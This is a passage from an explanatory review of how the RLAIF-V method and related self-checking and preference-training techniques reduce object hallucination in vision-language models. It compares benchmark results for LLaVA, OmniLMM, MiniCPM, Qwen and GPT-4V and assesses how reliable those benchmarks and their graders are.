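RLAIF-V barely changed the three hallucination scores and lowered the MM-Vet score by 4.9 points, more than any other dataset. On LLaVA 1.5 7B, the model that Yu and colleagues used, RLAIF-V raised the POPE score from 84.8 to 85.4 but lowered the HallusionBench score from 25.9 to 24.6. VLFeedback raised HallusionBench to 32.0 and lowered POPE to 74.8, so open-model feedback looks better on one test and GPT-4V feedback on the other.

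These results don't contradict the gains that Yu and colleagues report, because none of the nine tests measures how often a model invents objects in long descriptions. Wang and colleagues also trained for only one epoch, while RLAIF-V used four rounds of four epochs. They matched the training settings but apparently not the amount of data, since IPA has 89,000 pairs and another dataset has three million. They also had an interest in their own dataset performing best. Still, the drop on MM-Vet suggests that training against hallucination can make a model less useful in other ways.

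Madinei and colleagues did match the amount of data, training Qwen3.5-9B on equally large random samples from nine public datasets. They measured how often its captions mentioned an absent person. The rate was 64.8% before training, 66.6% after training on RLAIF-V, 64.0% with VLFeedback and 69.0% with RLHF-V. None of the nine datasets changed it by more than 5 points. Training on Madinei and colleagues' own pairs, built for this error, lowered it to 10.1%, slightly below the 12.5% in captions written by people.

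This test is narrow. The prompt asks for a one-sentence best guess at what might be happening, so "someone is preparing a meal" is not clearly a hallucination when the picture shows food on a stove. The paper's other comparison is broader. Qwen3.5-27B judged captions from before and after training, and Madinei and colleagues kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order. The judge preferred the new caption in 33.2% of these cases after training on RLAIF-V and in 44.5% after VLFeedback, so by this measure both datasets made the captions worse. Caption length hardly changed after RLAIF-V training, so brevity doesn't explain the result. But the judge belongs to the same family as the model being trained, and may have favored that family's usual style.

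The successful pairs in this experiment came from judgments of whole captions, which were not split into claims. Each model wrote one caption as usual and one under an instruction not to mention people, then chose between them. Current models evidently don't need to check claims one by one when captions are short and there is a single known error. This may not hold for long answers with several unknown errors, which claim checks are meant for.

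Both comparisons also test the RLAIF-V dataset more than the method, because Qwen2-VL and Qwen3.5 learned from the errors of older models instead of their own. If this mismatch makes the pairs less useful, the gains should be small. To test the method on a newer model, researchers would have to sample that model's own answers and check the claims in them.

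## Experiments in which a model checks its own claims

When a model checks its own answers, developers don't need a stronger model to label them. Training on these self-checks sharply reduced object hallucination in several models, even though a model tends to confirm most of its own invented objects when asked about them. The evidence is weaker for relations between objects and for Qwen2.5-VL, the newest model in these experiments.

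### Why checking can be easier than writing

Long answers contain errors partly because they contain many claims. If a model gets each claim wrong 5% of the time, independently, about 40% of its ten-claim answers contain at least one error. Self-checking won't catch these errors if the model makes the same mistakes when checking as when writing. Self-labelling works only if the model sometimes denies in a short answer what it asserted in a long one.

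It plausibly would, because each word in a description depends on the words before it. After "a kitchen with a stove, a table and a", the word "clock" is fairly likely whatever the picture shows. Asking "Is there a clock in the image?" removes most of that context.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM Can See?*, looked for this information inside the models. For each of the 32 layers in a 7-billion-parameter model, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the layer's output whether an object was in the image. The best probe was right about 80% of the time for objects the model wrongly mentioned, and accuracy was higher in earlier layers than at the end.

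They also measured LLaVA 1.5 7B's next-word probabilities at each layer when it was about to name an absent object. In the cases they analysed, a correct word was among the likely candidates. It was often clearly the most likely word between layers 20 and 28, but the hallucinated word was more likely in the final layer. When they removed the image, the hallucinated word was still a likely candidate 91% of the time, which suggests that language habits cause the hallucination. Adding the earlier layers' predictions to the final ones lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 45.0% to 37.8%, without training.

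A probe learns from correct labels, so it can find information that the model doesn't use when answering questions. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the answers directly in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. LLaVA 1.5 7B captioned 500 COCO photographs. For each hallucinated object, they asked the same model whether the object was in the image, and they deleted it from the caption if the model said "no". The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of object mentions that were hallucinated fell from 14.3% to 9.3%.

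The gap is real, but these figures also imply that the model denied only about 39% of the objects it had hallucinated and confirmed the rest. LLaVA 1.5 7B correctly answers "no" to 71.5% of AMBER's questions about absent objects, which were chosen by the benchmark's creators. The comparison is rough because the images differ, but it suggests that a model is unusually bad at spotting objects it has invented. Chen and colleagues asked only about hallucinated objects, so their test doesn't show how often the model would wrongly deny a real one.

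Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, checked 100 of LLaVA 1.5 7B's yes/no answers by hand. Its "no" answers were right 94% of the time for the existence of objects, 80% for attributes and 77% for relations. Each figure is imprecise because the 100 questions were spread over three types and two answers. But a model can miss most of the objects it invents and still be right about nearly all of those it rejects. In training, wrongly rejecting a true claim does more harm than missing a false one.

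### Training a model on its own checks

The main self-labelling experiment in RLAIF-V used OmniLMM 12B to write the answers and check the claims. Llama 3 split the answers into claims without seeing the images. In the 2025 version, Yu and colleagues report that the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 19.4% to 4.5% after four rounds. In the 2024 version, they report a fall from 12.2% to 3.3%.

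The improvement was smaller when people looked for every kind of error. On MHumanEval, they found hallucinations in 52.7% of answers before training and 35.6% after, a relative reduction of 32%, compared with 77% on Object HalBench. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that self-checks are most reliable for the existence of objects, though they tested a different model. Yu and colleagues did not train OmniLMM with any other labeler, so the experiment doesn't show how much more another labeler would have reduced its hallucinations.

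In their labeler comparison, LLaVA 1.5 7B checking its own claims achieved an estimated 43% of the improvement that the 34-billion-parameter labeler brought on Object HalBench (a final hallucination rate of 39.5%, compared with 20.6% with the larger labeler) and 56% of the improvement on AMBER accuracy. This result is weaker than OmniLMM's.

Han and colleagues obtained a much larger improvement from the same starting model. They drew three answers per prompt, asked the model about the claims in each, and preferred the answer with fewer "no" replies. Like Yu and colleagues, they found that ranking by the number of denied claims worked better than ranking by the share. For captions they asked only whether each object was present, because those questions gave the most useful signal.

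| Model | Experiment | Object HalBench before | After self-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniLMM 12B | Yu and colleagues | 19.4% | 4.5% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | Yu and colleagues | 53.6% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | Han and colleagues | 53.6% | 4.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Han and colleagues | 17.3% | 4.9% |
| LLaVA-LLaMA3 8B | Han and colleagues | 12.1% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Han and colleagues | 15.1% | 11.5% |

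The two results for LLaVA 1.5 7B differ by 35 points. Han and colleagues trained on about 46,600 pairs, while a round of RLAIF-V yields at most 8,000. Han and colleagues also took their caption images from COCO, the source of Object HalBench's photographs, and their questions targeted the same error that the benchmark counts. Their model's coverage on AMBER fell only from 51.4% to 50.2%, so it didn't simply stop mentioning things. On MMHal-Bench, which has more varied questions, its hallucination rate fell from 51.0% to 44.8%, a difference of six answers out of 96, which could be chance.

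The trained model also denied relations too often. Its accuracy on AMBER's relation questions fell from 73.9% to 64.5%. The precision and recall figures imply that it answered "no" to about 35% of these questions before training and 66% after, while the correct answer is "no" for about 41%. RLAIF-V 7B, which learned from the larger labeler, scores only 51.4% in the same comparison, so the problem isn't specific to self-labeling.

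For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, released in 2025, the fall from 15.1% to 11.5% could be due to chance with only 300 images. The share of its AMBER descriptions with a hallucination hardly changed (26.6% to 25.2%), but its accuracy on the yes/no questions rose from 80.6% to 84.7%, a gain too large to dismiss. In the study of captions that mention absent people, newer models also learned from their own judgments of that one narrow error.

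### Errors that the model approves

The main objection to self-labelling is that a model may approve the errors it tends to make, so that training leaves them in place or even reinforces them. Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen with no clock. The policy writes three answers that all mention a clock on the wall, and when the same model checks these claims, it confirms the clock each time.

| Answer | False claims | Actual errors | Rejected claims |
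|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clock | 1 | 0 |
| B | Clock, red kettle | 2 | 1 |
| C | Clock, red kettle, cat | 3 | 2 |

The possible pairs are A over B, A over C and B over C, and the clock appears in both answers in each pair, so no pair penalises it. If all three answers open with the same sentence about the clock, that sentence adds the same amount to both log-ratios in the DPO loss and cancels out. A perfect labeler wouldn't help with this or any other error that every answer shares.

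The labeler's mistake starts to matter when the answers differ. A fourth answer that leaves out the clock and has no errors would also score 0, so it would tie with A and a useful training pair would be lost. If a fifth answer correctly stated that the wall is bare, the labeler would reject that claim and A would win. Training would then make the model more likely to mention the clock, which is the reverse of the intended effect.

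The distinction helps explain why self-labelling can work with a labeller that misses most errors. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answer pairs, each about a different kitchen photograph, one answer invents a clock and the other is identical except that it omits the clock. If the model denies 39% of the clocks, 390 pairs favour the answer without one. The other 610 are ties, which are left out of training, and no pair favours the answer with the clock. The policy can then learn to mention clocks less readily in kitchens where it can't see one, including those where it would have confirmed the clock if asked.

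Han and colleagues' result is consistent with this explanation. If training removed only the errors that LLaVA 1.5 7B recognizes in its own captions, the share of captions with a hallucinated object should level off near 36%, the share in Chen and colleagues' deletion test. The self-labelled model in RLAIF-V ended up close to that, at 39.5%, but Han and colleagues' model reached 4.7%. The prompts and starting rates differ somewhat, but probably not enough to explain this gap.

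The explanation fails for errors that the labeler approves every time, such as always mistaking one object for another, and more images would not help with those. A direct test would check whether the original model confirms the errors that remain after training, but neither Yu and colleagues nor Han and colleagues report such a test.

### Self-preference in text models

Research on text models has examined a related problem, in which a model judging answers prefers its own. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies overstated this preference. Those studies measured how strongly a judge favored its own answer when that answer was worse than a rival's. But a judge that couldn't answer a question correctly may also be unable to recognize a correct answer, whoever wrote it.

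Roytburg and colleagues separated self-preference from evaluator uncertainty by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rated its own wrong answers as better with an average probability of 54.1%, compared with 34.1% for other models' wrong answers, so only the 20-point difference counts as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, evaluator uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the bias that earlier methods measured. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance, but some bias remained, especially in larger models.

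*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts. A program confirmed that each draft broke an instruction, such as a requirement to use capital letters, and that a proposed edit fixed it. Models rejected 15.3% of valid edits to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4% of the same edits. The difference could be due to chance, and with only 85 drafts the test can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points. The other models varied widely in how strict they were.

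These findings are only partly reassuring for images. A model's favoritism toward its own writing should matter little in RLAIF-V, because the labeler sees one short question instead of the answer, and the same model wrote both answers in the pair. The objection concerns shared errors, which Roytburg and colleagues subtract. Their result suggests that a judge often goes wrong on questions it can't answer itself, a weakness that a self-labelling model has to overcome. Guey and Bougault's edits concern wording and format, which a text model can check without interpreting a picture.

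### Adding information from outside the model

One way to reduce shared errors is to add a score with different errors. *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (2024) describes a method in which a model writes an answer sentence by sentence and keeps several candidates at each step. The model's own language decoder gives each sentence an initial score. This score alone would favor a sentence that mentions a clock in a kitchen, whether or not the image shows one, because the sentence is likely as text. The method therefore combines it with a measure of how well the sentence matches the image. The answers with the highest and lowest total scores form a preference pair, and the model trains on these pairs before writing new answers.

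*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison in which this method lowered the share of LLaVA 1.5 7B's descriptions containing a hallucinated object from 51.0% to 28.0%. RLAIF-V, which uses a larger labeler, reached 20.8%. The paper groups Calibrated Self-Rewarding with methods that use outside open models, so the result for Calibrated Self-Rewarding is not evidence for self-checks alone.

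Chen and colleagues' own training method, OSCAR, also relies on outside information. It tries several possible next sentences, continues them into full descriptions, and judges the earlier sentences by the scores of those descriptions. The model itself checks each sentence for objects that aren't in the photograph, but a separate gate gives a full description no credit for quality if it names any object missing from the photograph's human labels.

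After one round, the self-check alone lowered the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object only from 49.0% to 46.7%, and adding the search lowered it to 45.6%. The search and the gate without the self-check lowered it to 44.0%, while all three together lowered it to 32.0%. The self-check therefore helped substantially, but only in combination with human labels. The self-check is also a harder task than RLAIF-V's, because the model has to judge a whole sentence that may name several objects. The evidence isn't entirely consistent, since a baseline that Chen and colleagues describe as using the same hallucination reward without the search reached 38.4%.

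Lu and colleagues build training pairs without asking the model to judge its claims. They use the model's own answer as the preferred one and replace some of its sentences with false ones to make the rejected answer. A program finds objects that often appear together in the model's answers, and the model writes a sentence about a missing one without seeing the image. In the kitchen example, this could produce a rejected answer with an invented clock, even if the model would have confirmed the clock when asked. One round of training on about 23,000 images lowered the hallucination rate from 51.0% to 38.1%. However, the method misses most errors already in the original answer because they remain in both the preferred and rejected answers.

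### Repeated rounds

RLAIF-V samples new answers in every round to limit distribution shift, in which preference data go out of date as the policy changes. In the kitchen example, the pair A over B helps while the policy often writes "red kettle". Once the policy rarely writes it, DPO gives the pair little weight, and further passes through the data have little effect.

In the 2024 version, Yu and colleagues compared repeated rounds of DPO with a single round in the self-labelling set-up with OmniLMM. The single round levelled off quickly, while repeated rounds continued to lower hallucination on Object HalBench and raise the overall win rate on RefoMB. Repeated rounds probably help because they use fresh answers, but the policy may also drift further from its starting point, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

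Chen and colleagues report hallucination and coverage after each of three rounds of OSCAR. They define hallucination as the share of Object HalBench descriptions with at least one hallucinated object, and they measure coverage on AMBER.

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, hallucination | 49.0% | 32.0% | 28.6% | 27.6% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, coverage | 49.6% | 46.0% | 45.4% | 45.7% |
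| LLaVA 1.5 13B, hallucination | 44.8% | 16.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B, coverage | 50.9% | 45.8% | 48.7% | 47.6% |

The first round produced more than 70% of the total reduction in both models. Later rounds helped, particularly with the larger model, and did not reduce coverage much further. But each round added 120,000 pairs, and Chen and colleagues did not try one round with all 360,000.

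Lu and colleagues' results suggest that such a control matters, because one round on more data can do better than several rounds on less. Three rounds on their smaller dataset lowered hallucination to 31.7%, while a single round on 130,000 images lowered it to 23.2%. However, the larger dataset had nearly twice as many images as the three rounds combined, counting repeats, and the number of false sentences in the rejected answers also varied across the repeated rounds.

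Repeated self-labelling also requires deciding whether to update the labeller along with the policy. OSCAR uses the updated model for its checks, while RLAIF-V keeps the original one. Han and colleagues' results for LLaVA 1.5 7B suggest that an updated labeller would catch more invented objects in a second round, but that its rejections of claims about relations would be less reliable. After training, the model correctly denied 91.7% of absent objects on AMBER, up from 71.5%, but the share of its "no" answers about relations that were right fell from 72.0% to 54.5%.

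## Benchmark results for the trained models

Yu and colleagues trained two models, RLAIF-V 7B (from LLaVA 1.5 7B) and the self-labelled RLAIF-V 12B (from OmniLMM 12B), and both invent far fewer objects than before training. The evidence for the "Super GPT-4V Trustworthiness" in the paper's title is mixed. RLAIF-V 12B clearly beats GPT-4V at naming only objects that are in the picture, but its lead on broader tests could be due to chance, and GPT-4V's answers are much more helpful.

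### Scores before and after training

The table shows the scores in the 2025 version. MMStar, which the earlier experiments didn't use, has 1,500 multiple-choice questions that test general visual abilities. Its scores show whether training against hallucination harms those abilities. The RefoMB scores come from its 99-question development split.

| Measure | LLaVA 1.5 7B | RLAIF-V 7B | OmniLMM 12B | RLAIF-V 12B | GPT-4V |
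|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lower is better* | | | | | |
| Object HalBench, responses | 54.5% | 10.5% | 19.4% | 4.5% | 13.6% |
| Object HalBench, mentions | 27.8% | 5.2% | 10.9% | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| MHumanEval | 67.1% | 44.5% | 52.7% | 35.6% | 45.9% |
| MMHal-Bench | 63.5% | 32.3% | 36.5% | 32.3% | 28.1% |
| *Higher is better* | | | | | |
| AMBER accuracy | 73.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% | 88.0% | 83.4% |
| MMStar accuracy | 33.3% | 35.4% | 39.7% | 40.9% | 50.4% |
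| RefoMB, trustworthiness | 36.9% | 47.2% | 44.7% | 58.1% | 50.0% |
| RefoMB, overall | 16.2% | 22.5% | 18.5% | 28.3% | 50.0% |

In their abstract, Yu and colleagues credit RLAIF-V 7B with an 80.7% drop in object hallucination and a 33.7% drop in hallucination of all kinds. Both are relative reductions. The first is based on the response-level rate on Object HalBench, which fell by 44.0 points from 54.5% (44.0/54.5 = 80.7%). The second is based on the rate on MHumanEval, which fell by 22.6 points from 67.1% (22.6/67.1 = 33.7%).

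The second figure is lower mainly because MHumanEval covers every kind of error. People still found a hallucination in 65 of the trained RLAIF-V 7B's 146 answers. The model's descriptions seldom mention objects that aren't in the image, but they often contain other errors.

The gains on the other tests are uneven. On MMHal-Bench, the number of hallucinated answers fell from 61 to 31 out of 96 for the 7B model, but only from 35 to 31 for the 12B model, a drop that could be chance. AMBER accuracy rose by 3.3 points for the 7B model and 1.5 for the 12B model. Training on POVID's deliberately inserted errors brought another 7B model to 82.9%, well above RLAIF-V 7B. The gains on MMStar are small enough to be chance, but they suggest that training caused no large loss of general ability.

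Yu and colleagues also write that RLAIF-V 7B surpasses its labeler, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, on Object HalBench. The labeler's response-level hallucination rate is 12.6%, which is 2.1 points higher than RLAIF-V 7B's, but with about 300 descriptions per model, a gap of that size is well within chance. The labeler remains ahead on AMBER (81.4%) and far ahead on MMStar (51.6%). Still, a much weaker model matched its labeler at avoiding invented objects, which copying the labeler's answers would not obviously achieve.

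### How the 2024 scores differ

Several of the scores before training differ between the two versions of the paper, although LLaVA 1.5 and OmniLMM are published models whose scores should be the same in both. The scores after training also differ. Each cell in the table gives the score before and after training.

| Measure | 7B, 2024 version | 7B, 2025 version | 12B, 2024 version | 12B, 2025 version |
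|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses | 53.6 → 8.5% | 54.5 → 10.5% | 12.2 → 3.3% | 19.4 → 4.5% |
| Object HalBench, mentions | 25.2 → 4.3% | 27.8 → 5.2% | 6.2 → 1.8% | 10.9 → 2.9% |
| MHumanEval | 65.1 → 37.7% | 67.1 → 44.5% | 50.7 → 29.5% | 52.7 → 35.6% |
| MMHal-Bench | 51.0 → 29.2% | 63.5 → 32.3% | 36.5 → 29.2% | 36.5 → 32.3% |
| RefoMB, trustworthiness | 30.8 → 47.5% | 36.9 → 47.2% | 48.0 → 62.1% | 44.7 → 58.1% |

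The headline figures for RLAIF-V 7B's reduction in object hallucination are not directly comparable either, because they use different rates. In the 2024 version, Yu and colleagues report a reduction of 82.9%, based on the mention-level rate, which fell from 25.2% to 4.3%. The equivalent reduction in the 2025 version is 81.3%. The 2025 headline figure of 80.7% is instead based on the response-level rate, for which the 2024 reduction was 84.1%. The introduction to the 2024 version gives a reduction of 81.0%, which doesn't match the results table for either rate.

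The reported reduction in overall hallucination changed more between the 2024 and 2025 versions, falling from 42.1% to 33.7% for the 7B model and from 41.8% to 32.4% for the 12B model. The 2024 version reports 29.5% as the 12B model's hallucination rate on MHumanEval. The same number appears in the 2025 version, but as the rate after picking the best of 16 sampled answers.

The trained models are probably the same in both versions, because their AMBER and MMStar scores are identical to the decimal. Models answer those tests with only a "yes", a "no" or a letter. The scores that changed all come from longer answers, so Yu and colleagues most likely generated and graded new ones. Several of the 2025 RefoMB scores for single abilities are fractions that one pass over the questions can't produce, so the team may also have repeated some tests. If they averaged several passes, the newer figures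 are more reliable.

The changes also show how much scores on these benchmarks can vary without any training. LLaVA 1.5 gave 49 hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench in one version and 61 in the other. On MHumanEval, people found hallucinations in 43 of RLAIF-V 12B's answers the first time and 52 the second. Differences of this size between two models in the same table are therefore weak evidence that one hallucinates less than the other.

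### The comparison with GPT-4V

Yu and colleagues say RLAIF-V 12B is substantially more trustworthy than GPT-4V on the AMBER, RefoMB, MHumanEval and Object HalBench benchmarks. The claim is best supported on Object HalBench, where the gap of 9.1 points is about twice what chance would explain. RLAIF-V 7B leads GPT-4V there by only 3.1 points, which could be due to chance.

MHumanEval is the broadest test of truthfulness with human judges. People found hallucinations in 52 of RLAIF-V 12B's 146 answers and 67 of GPT-4V's, or 35.6% and 45.9%. The gap is 10.3 points. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the 95% margin on that gap is

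$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.356 \times 0.644}{146} + \frac{0.459 \times 0.541}{146}} \approx 0.112,$$

or about 11 points, so the interval runs from roughly −1 to 21. RLAIF-V 12B is probably better, but the test doesn't settle it. Both models answered the same questions, and a paired comparison of the verdicts on each one might give a narrower margin. In the 2024 version, the gap was 16.4 points, which is clearly larger than chance. RLAIF-V 7B's lead in the 2025 version amounts to two answers.

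The earlier RLHF-V work also reports 45.9% for GPT-4V, so Yu and colleagues seem to have reused that figure instead of having people label GPT-4V's answers again. The comparison would favor GPT-4V if the later annotators were stricter than the first ones, or RLAIF-V if they were more lenient.

OmniLMM beat GPT-4V by 3.1 points on AMBER before any training, and training added only 1.5 more. GPT-4V did slightly better on MMHal-Bench, which is missing from Yu and colleagues' list, with 27 hallucinated answers against 31 for RLAIF-V 12B.

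On RefoMB's test split, RLAIF-V 12B's trustworthiness win rate against GPT-4V is 54.8%, compared with 58.1% on the development split used in the main results. The test split has 261 questions, more than twice as many as the development split. Its margin of error is up to 6 points either way, so the result is compatible with a tie. The 2024 version gives 57.5% on the test split, which would be a narrow but real lead.

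The overall win rate, which also takes helpfulness into account, is only 25.9%, up from 16.5% before training. GPT-4 still preferred GPT-4V's answer about three times out of four, even though RLAIF-V 12B's answers contained no more hallucinations. MiniGemini, an open model with 34 billion parameters, does worse than RLAIF-V 12B on trustworthiness (48.1%) but better overall (38.1%). This fits RLAIF-V's scoring rule, which penalizes false claims and gives no credit for useful ones.

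The 2024 version includes a second test of helpfulness, LLaVA Bench, which covers conversation, detailed description and complex reasoning. RLAIF-V 12B scored 74.3 and GPT-4V 93.1. The 2025 version omits this benchmark, so its readers have less evidence of how far the model trails GPT-4V on measures other than truthfulness.

### How reliable the graders are

GPT-4 grades both RefoMB and MMHal-Bench. Humans checked its verdicts on 100 pairs of answers for each benchmark, drawn from a pool of six models that included GPT-4V and both RLAIF-V models. They agreed with GPT-4 on 96 pairs for RefoMB (95% interval about 90–98%) and 85 for MMHal-Bench (about 77–91%), so RefoMB's grading looks better. It also produced only 9 ties, compared with 34 on MMHal-Bench.

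These figures are for choices between two answers from models of very different strength. They don't measure how often GPT-4 correctly decides whether a single answer contains a hallucination, which the MMHal-Bench rate depends on. Agreement could also be lower when two strong models give similar answers.

RefoMB may have other biases that the agreement check might not reveal. GPT-4V drafted the image descriptions that GPT-4 relies on, using six prompts. GPT-4 merged the drafts, and people then corrected and extended them over at least three rounds. The final descriptions may still include more of the details that GPT-4V tends to mention than of those that other models mention, which would favour GPT-4V's answers.

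The grading instructions may have the opposite effect. They define a hallucination as anything that conflicts with the description or is missing from it, so a true detail that the annotators overlooked counts as an error, and longer answers have more such details. Yu and colleagues also promise GPT-4 a $100,000 tip for every additional hallucination it finds, which may lead it to report too many. They don't report how long the models' answers are, so the net effect on the comparison is unclear.

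### Text reading and other abilities

RefoMB sorts its questions into eight abilities. The table gives trustworthiness win rates against GPT-4V on the test split, from the 2025 version.

| Ability | Questions | LLaVA 1.5 7B | RLAIF-V 7B | OmniLMM 12B | RLAIF-V 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine details | 61 | 50.0% | 59.8% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| General impression | 50 | 31.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 55.0% |
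| Relations | 38 | 36.8% | 39.5% | 35.5% | 56.6% |
| Creative writing | 33 | 22.7% | 39.4% | 43.9% | 54.0% |
| Inferring attributes | 32 | 42.2% | 35.9% | 48.4% | 55.7% |
| Text reading | 28 | 33.9% | 37.5% | 33.9% | 32.1% |
| Changes over time | 11 | 40.9% | 36.4% | 36.4% | 63.6% |
| Logic, code and mathematics | 8 | 12.5% | 31.3% | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Among the six abilities with more than 20 questions, only fine details and creative writing improved by around 10 points or more in both models. Fine details include objects and their colours, materials and shapes, which a labeler can check directly against the image. Most of the other abilities have too few questions for firm conclusions. For example, one model improved and the other got worse at inferring attributes, such as what an object is for or who a person is.

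Training hardly improved text reading. Across all 39 text-reading questions in both splits, OmniLMM's win rate was about 32% before and after training, while LLaVA 1.5's rose from about 29% to 34%. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate gain, but training may not help much with text reading. If the letters are too blurred for the model to make out, all of its sampled answers may be wrong, and then no preference pair will contain the correct reading. The labeler also has to read the text to know which answer is right. Yao and colleagues credit the text-reading ability of their own models largely to higher image resolution, which preference pairs can't provide.

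Logic is another weak area, though only eight questions test it. On these questions, the trustworthiness win rate rose by about 20 points in both models but stayed below a third, and RLAIF-V 7B's overall win rate was 0% before and after training. In the 2025 version, Yu and colleagues name logical reasoning and complex tasks as goals for future feedback.

### Use in released models

The MiniCPM-V models from the open-source group OpenBMB are the clearest example of claim checking used outside a research experiment. Tianyu Yu and Yuan Yao, who developed RLAIF-V, also worked on these models, so OpenBMB's use of the method isn't an independent endorsement.

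Yao and colleagues applied RLAIF-V as the last training stage of MiniCPM-V 2.0 and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. They tested its effect by comparing MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 with and without that stage.

| Measure | Without RLAIF-V | With RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses (lower is better) | 13.1% | 10.3% |
| Object HalBench, mentions (lower is better) | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| OpenCompass, average of 11 benchmarks | 64.5 | 65.1 |
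| LLaVA Bench | 85.4 | 86.7 |
| MathVista | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| MMMU | 46.2 | 45.8 |
| MME | 2039.8 | 2024.6 |

Yao and colleagues report the Object HalBench results of this comparison as the share of responses or mentions without a hallucination (86.9% and 89.7% for responses). The table shows them as hallucination rates instead.

The response-level rate fell by 2.8 points, or about a fifth, which could be chance. For LLaVA 1.5, it fell by four fifths. The smaller effect is unsurprising, because the model hallucinated less to begin with and Yao and colleagues used only 6,000 preference pairs, while four rounds of RLAIF-V can produce up to 32,000. General ability stayed about the same, with small losses on MMMU and MME and small gains elsewhere. But Wang, Liao and colleagues found a loss of 4.9 points on MM-Vet when they trained Qwen2-VL on the RLAIF-V dataset. Yao and colleagues used their model's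 own answers, which may explain the difference.

Yao and colleagues report that MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 hallucinates less than GPT-4V on Object HalBench, though its hallucination rate without RLAIF-V (13.1%) was already about the same as GPT-4V's (13.6%). MiniCPM-V 2.0 had a rate of 14.5%, compared with 21.6% for version 1.0, which had no RLAIF-V stage. Version 2.0 also had higher image resolution and an additional pre-training stage, so the improvement can't be credited to claim checking alone.

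*MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) describes two uses of claim checks. The first is in the DPO stage, which now covers video as well as images. The second is to filter the examples of long step-by-step reasoning used in supervised fine-tuning, which requires no preference pairs. The developers check these examples for correct final answers, false claims and meaningless repetition before training on them.

The report credits the RLAIF-V stage with the model's low hallucination rates. Its controlled experiments test other parts of the training, such as the mix of short and long reasoning, but none removes RLAIF-V. The comparison with other models can't isolate the effect of RLAIF-V either, because those models differ in data, architecture and training.

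In *MiniCPM-o 4.5*, Cui, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied RLAIF-V to a model that listens and speaks while it watches live video. They used it as the final step of reinforcement learning, after training for reasoning and instruction following. They write that what the model learned from images and text also reduced hallucination in live interaction. But the one live-interaction benchmark they report, on sports video, measures win rate rather than hallucination rate.

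### Whether the benchmarks still separate models

The next table compares RLAIF-V 12B and GPT-4V with newer models, using figures from the 2025 and 2026 MiniCPM reports. Dashes mark benchmarks that the 2026 report doesn't use.

| Model | Scores from | Object HalBench, responses | MMHal-Bench | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | RLAIF-V, 2025 version | 13.6% | 28.1% | 50.4% |
| RLAIF-V 12B | RLAIF-V, 2025 version | 4.5% | 32.3% | 40.9% |
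| MiniCPM-V 4.5 8B | 2025 report | 9.3% | 19.4% | 72.1% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 2025 report | 12.3% | 22.9% | 72.9% |
| InternVL3 8B | 2025 report | 11.3% | 24.3% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 2025 report | 13.7% | 31.6% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 2025 report | 17.0% | 38.2% | 70.5% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 9B | 2026 report | – | 24.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 2026 report | – | 29.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 2026 report | – | 31.6% | 68.5% |
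| InternVL3.5 8B | 2026 report | – | 34.7% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2026 report | – | 23.9% | 75.8% |

MiniCPM-V 4.5 has the lowest hallucination rates of the five models in the 2025 report, but it answered in reasoning mode, and its scores are averages over three runs. Of the other four models, only GLM-4.1V also reasoned before answering. MiniCPM-V 4.5 leads GLM-4.1V by 3.0 points on Object HalBench and 3.5 on MMHal-Bench, and both differences could be due to chance.

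Object HalBench scores are now a poor guide to a model's general quality. RLAIF-V 12B has about half the hallucination rate of MiniCPM-V 4.5, although it scores 31 points lower on MMStar, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL does worse on Object HalBench than the 7-billion one. Among the five models in the 2025 report, only the gap between the best and the worst is clearly larger than chance would explain. Yu and colleagues had already described common object hallucination as "mostly eliminated" when they introduced RefoMB. Cui and colleagues use MMHal-Bench and HallusionBench instead of Object HalBench to measure hallucination.

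MMHal-Bench does no better at separating the models in the 2026 report. Their hallucination rates run from 23.9% to 34.7%, a difference of about ten answers out of 96, which could be chance. Three of the five have a higher rate than GPT-4V did, although all five beat GPT-4V by at least 18 points on MMStar. The grader may set a floor on the measured rates, which is more plausible than vision-language models improving so much in general and not at all in truthfulness. The grader, GPT-4, has only a list of objects and one human-written answer for comparison, so it may count correct details as hallucinations when a strong model mentions more than the list contains.

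On HallusionBench, the ranking depends on whether the models reason first. When they answer directly, MiniCPM-o 4.5 leads with 63.2, ahead of Qwen3-VL 8B (61.1) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (59.1). In reasoning mode, Qwen3-VL 8B scores highest (65.4), just above GPT-5 (65.2), and MiniCPM-o 4.5 scores lowest (62.6), though all five models tested are within 3 points of one another. On these tests, small open models scored about as well as the larger proprietary models in the report.

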